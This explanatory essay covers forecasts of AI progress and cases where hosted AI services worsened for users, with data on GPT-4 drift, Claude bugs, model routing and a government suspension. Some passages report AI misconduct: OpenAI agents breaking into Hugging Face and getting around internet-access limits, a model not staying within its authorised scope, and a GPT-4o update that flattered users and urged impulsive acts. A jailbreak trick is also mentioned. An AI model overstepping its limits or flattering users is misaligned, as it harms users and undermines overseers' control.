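Growth in AI spending will almost certainly slow within a few years. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. At that growth rate, they would be spending about $12.6 trillion a year by 2031, around two-fifths of what the whole US economy produces today. Power is also a constraint. Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre that Epoch lists, uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

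Progress could continue at the same speed if companies learned to get more out of each dollar, and they now have AI to help with the research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

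This estimate warrants caution. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also said that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress will slow when spending does, though AI could offset some of that slowdown if METR is right.

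The acceleration is also easier to see inside Anthropic than outside it. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The doubling appears when the chart includes unreleased models. Customers may therefore see slower progress than the developers do, at least until those models reach them.

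Developers can also choose to slow down. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing all other tool-use training of its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

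These pauses were too short to visibly affect the trend. At 14 ECI points a year, the index rises about half a point in two weeks, roughly the difference between o1's scores in two editions of Epoch's table. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A longer slowdown would be easy to see. If AI research ran at a quarter of its current speed, as Tao Lin of Anthropic wants, and the index slowed in proportion, a gain the size of the one from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would take more than four years instead of 13 months.

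A claim about how fast AI will improve is therefore partly a prediction about people. An engineer who expected clock speeds to stall had to understand transistors, but someone forecasting AI also has to guess how companies and governments will react to the next accident.

### Fast and slow forecasts

In 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*. As Naam describes it, AI would by now be doing software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, they would grow from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028.

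The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of experts and forecasters with strong track records give much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100, and expected it around 2050 if it did. Together, those answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

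The forecasts differ partly because the groups are forecasting different things. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so a single lasting weakness, such as writing novels, could delay AGI for decades. The forecast in *AI 2027* depends on AI becoming very good at software and AI research, after which it would speed up its own development and overcome its other weaknesses much sooner.

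The groups therefore disagree most about whether skill at tasks a computer can check will carry over to work that needs judgement. METR's findings at Anthropic support the fast forecast, because AI already seems to be speeding up research. METR's tests of judgement support the slow forecast, as do the accounts of OpenAI's researchers, who mostly credit people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Data from inside the companies over the next few years should help settle the question, if the companies publish it.

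Forecasters on both sides could agree that today's AI is the worst anyone will ever use and still make forecasts about twenty years apart. Any support for the claim about pace comes from the test scores, the time horizons and the reasons for expecting them to keep rising, and the slogan adds nothing to that evidence.

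## When AI services became worse for their users

Most people use AI through a hosted service, where the company chooses which model runs and can change it overnight. The best models have improved greatly since 2023, but users of particular services have repeatedly found that things stopped working after a change. The causes range from careless updates to a government order.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

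By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used the same tasks to compare a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had frozen in March with one from June.

| Task | What counted as success | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | Right answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
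| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | Right answer | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| US medical licensing exam | Right answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Easy programming problems | Code works exactly as the model wrote it | 52% | 10% |
| Looking up and combining several facts | Exact match with the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion-poll questions | The model gives an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |

(A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits.)

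GPT-3.5, the older model, instead improved on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%. James Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Some of the largest changes were in how GPT-4 formatted its answers. The June version put extra quotation marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but stop the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June solutions worked, compared with 52% of the March ones. A programmer who copied the code by hand would have found the June version better, but software that ran the answers automatically would have broken. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time, but the June version kept capitalising the first letter and complied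 only 0.5% of the time.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the first version of the study for testing only prime numbers, which meant the right answer was always yes. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that both versions of GPT-4 guessed instead of really checking. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the study did not show a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat. Companies do regularly fine-tune a finished model, and this affects which of its abilities it uses.

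The table's figures for prime numbers come from a revised version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 other numbers. The March version's score of 84% does not fully answer the objection, even though always guessing "prime" would score only 50%. About two-thirds of the non-prime numbers in the range that Chen and colleagues used are even or end in 5, so someone who looked only at the last digit, rejected those numbers and called the rest prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left such easy numbers out of their own test. They may therefore have been right that the March version was no better at real prime testing, but it may still have been more useful than the June version, which said "not prime" 98.7% of the time.

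Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. Users work out by trial and error how to get good answers from a model, and an update can make their methods useless. OpenAI let developers keep using older versions, but only for a few months.

ChatGPT's scores on fixed tests also went up and down in 2023. In *ChatLog* (2023), its score on questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 58 to 48 between March and April. Its score at identifying emotions in a text rose from 25 to 29 between June and July, then fell back to 25 by September.

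Newer models can change in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A developer who had tested the model once and kept the same name in their software would have had no warning of the change.

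### Updates and bugs that companies had to undo

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the model began to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

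OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good on their own. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

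OpenAI released the flattering version because people liked its answers, and by that measure it was an improvement. Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote the Prospect column about search engines, had this kind of problem in mind. According to UMass (2025), he argues that chatbots may not keep improving unless companies seriously consider how they interpret people's feedback.

A service can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes worse answers from its Claude models that August and September to three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for very long documents. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. Engineers had removed a workaround that hid this third bug because they thought they had fixed the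 underlying problem.

The first bug affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model when it appeared on 5 August. A routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers then increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a rare fault can reach many people when each of them sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of being affected. The damage was also uneven, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too.

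Users noticed the drop in quality before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company admitted that its tests were too noisy and had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It also said that it never reduces quality because of high demand.

Claude Code got worse again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

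- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking Claude did before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Users could raise it again, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to save computing costs by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
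- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Developers who connected their own software directly to Claude's models were unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models were not to blame. The Decoder linked the episode to an industry-wide shortage of computing power, which was also causing outages and raising prices. That shortage gives companies a reason to use less computing power on each answer, even if they don't intend to lower its quality.

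### When the service picks the model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models of different strengths. A *router*, software that estimates how hard a request is, chose between them. Ethan Mollick, who had early access, asked for a picture of an otter using a laptop on a plane, drawn in computer code. This is hard because the model has to draw without seeing the result. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he wrote that about two-thirds of the time GPT-5 treated the request as easy and instantly produced a much worse picture. Adding "think hard" to the request made him more likely to get a better model, and paying customers could choose one themselves.

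The models called GPT-5 differed widely in performance. In a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5 came first at its highest setting, but at its lowest it ranked below the older GPT-4.1 (Mollick, cited in Willison, 2025).

A router can make a service better for some users and worse for others. Suppose the strong model gets 90% of hard tasks right, the weak one gets 40%, and the router sends two-thirds of hard tasks to the weak one. The service then gets about 57% of them right, which is much better for someone who always used the weak model but much worse for someone who used to choose the strong one.

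Mollick thought routing would help most people, because ChatGPT's old default had kept them on fast, weak models and many had never seen what AI could do. Routing also saves OpenAI money, since longer thinking uses more computing power. There is also a technical case for it. In Fortune (2025), Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, said it was hard to build one model that is best at everything.

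### Profits, lock-in and Character.AI

Companies can also make a service worse because doing so is profitable. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this "enshittification". According to *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (Doctorow, 2024), an online platform starts by treating its users well. Once they are locked in, it treats them worse to benefit its business customers, such as advertisers, and later squeezes those customers too. The New Republic's *How Much Worse Could the Internet Get?* stresses that Doctorow thinks companies do this on purpose and is not describing ordinary wear and tear.

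What protects users is being able to leave. According to Doctorow (2023), in *Don’t Be Evil*, companies used to have to weigh what they gained by making a service worse against what they lost when people went elsewhere. Suppose a company earns m dollars a month from each user, a change such as adding adverts would bring in another e dollars from each user who stays, and a share s of users would leave. The change pays if:

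(1 − s) × (m + e) > m, which means s < e / (m + e)

If m is $10 and e is $2, the company earns more as long as fewer than one user in six leaves. If a quarter leave, it earns $9 instead of $10 for every user it had before.

Someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question can switch to a rival in minutes. Switching is harder for a company that has built its software around one model, or for a person whose chatbot has stored months of details about them. Doctorow's argument therefore predicts more trouble for these users than for casual ones.

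404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* applies Cory Doctorow's term "enshittification" to Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Users complained about adverts, tighter limits on free use, new filters and intrusive age checks. The company had removed several models they liked and replaced them with a set called Pipsqueak 2. One user called the new model "lobotomized", and a feedback thread with 1,000 comments was almost entirely negative.

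These are users' complaints, and nobody in the article compared the old and new models on the same conversations. People who are happy with an app also rarely post about it. The adverts and limits are easier to verify, since anyone who opens the app can see them. 404 Media blames the changes on the cost of running AI and growing regulation. Families of users who killed themselves are suing the company, so some of the filters that annoy adult users may protect vulnerable ones. Several online groups had formed to look for alternatives, which suggests that many users did not feel locked in.

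### Suspended, restricted and withdrawn models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

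The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce, and McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) warned businesses that the models had come back with new safeguards and changes to access. During the 19-day suspension, the best model available to Anthropic customers was worse than the one available on 11 June, although the technology had not changed.

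Two days before the order, Anthropic had backed down over another kind of restriction, hidden limits on what Claude Fable 5 could do. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit does more harm than an announced one, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable of the task or has been restricted, and may waste days looking for the fault in their own work.

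OpenAI openly restricts the public version of GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced hacking requests, and gives only selected testers the model's full abilities. A security engineer who wants to test her own company's defences may therefore find the public version less useful than a weaker model that would help her. But the full model could also help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, so the restricted version may be better overall even if it is worse for her.

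GPT-4's changes in 2023 involved a similar trade-off. Chen and colleagues asked it 100 questions that it was not supposed to answer directly. The March version answered 21% of them and the June version answered 5%. When they added a well-known trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the rates rose to 78% and 31%. Most people would call the June version's lower rates an improvement, but its refusals were also much shorter, so a user with an innocent reason for asking learned less about what was wrong with the question.

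Companies retire models too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, OpenAI's newer models did better on most tests, but that didn't help people who preferred GPT-4o's style and could not download a copy.

Holding back a new model is different, because users keep what they already have. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra. Releasing GPT-6.1 on time might have given them a more capable model that was less safe to leave alone with their files, because it did not reliably keep to its assigned tasks. The delay was a problem mainly for anyone who had planned a product around an October release.

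### How long the declines lasted

Defenders of the slogan can fairly reply that most of these problems were short.

| Problem | Dates | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 to 29 April 2025 | OpenAI restored the previous version |
| Three Claude bugs | 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Anthropic fixed them |
| Changes to Claude Code | 4 March to 20 April 2026 | Anthropic reversed or fixed them |
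| Fable 5 suspension | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | The government lifted its order |

Better models have also overtaken the ones that declined. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 may have been bad at spotting prime numbers, but nobody has to use it today. Someone who compares a service with what they had two years earlier will usually find a large improvement. None of these events affected people running an open-weight model on their own machines.

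However, the table is a biased sample, because companies write detailed reports about faults they have found and fixed. They have less reason to report a decline that nobody noticed, or one that they chose and mean to keep, such as Character.AI's adverts.

Short problems can also add up. From August 2025 to July 2026, at least one of the three Anthropic problems in the table affected some Claude users on about 100 days. Many users would have noticed nothing on most of those days, but a company that depends on the service every day needs a backup even if average quality keeps rising.

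### How to tell a regression from an impression

People can believe a model has got worse when it hasn't. In July 2023, Willison (2023) thought users were probably just noticing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off. He also complained that OpenAI published too little about its changes for anyone to build dependable software on its models.

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated users' complaints that Codex, its programming tool, was getting worse, and found evidence of both small faults in the service and changes in how people used it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. It did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation several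 times to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions did this. Users were connecting more outside tools as well. Some may therefore have had worse results because they were using Codex differently.

To find out which explanation applies, a user needs a set of test tasks with known right answers, preferably taken from their own work and saved before any trouble starts. Each time they run the tests, they should record:

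- the exact model version, with its date if the company gives one, because a plain name such as "GPT-5" can refer to different versions over time
- the date, the version of the app and the thinking setting
- the exact wording of the request and any tools the model could use
- the full answer, so that they can later separate a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong format.

They should also run the same tests several times on one version, to see how much its answers vary by chance. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed, so chance alone could not explain the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that none of the earlier studies it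 reviewed stated the smallest change their methods could detect.

The number of tasks matters a great deal. If a model passes a share p₁ of n different tasks before a change and p₂ after it, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

Suppose a service's pass rate falls from 80% to 70%. The standard error of that drop is 8.6 points if each test has 50 tasks, so the drop could easily be chance. With 400 tasks it is 3 points, and the drop is almost certainly real. A fall from 80% to 77% is about the size of the one Anthropic found after it told Claude to be brief. A user would need about 1,500 tasks for that drop to be twice the standard error, though usually fewer if they run the same tasks both times and compare the results task by task. Few individuals could detect a change that small, but most would notice one like GPT-4's, when the share of its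 code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) warn that a test result may reflect the particular prompt instead of the model, so it helps to try each task in two or three wordings. If only one wording has stopped working, the user can switch to another. Repeating the tests on different days and from different accounts also helps, because a fault like Anthropic's in August 2025 may affect some users badly and others not at all.

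If the test scores have not changed but everyday work seems worse, the cause may be the user's setup. The Codex team advised users to start a new conversation, keep it short and connect as few tools as possible.
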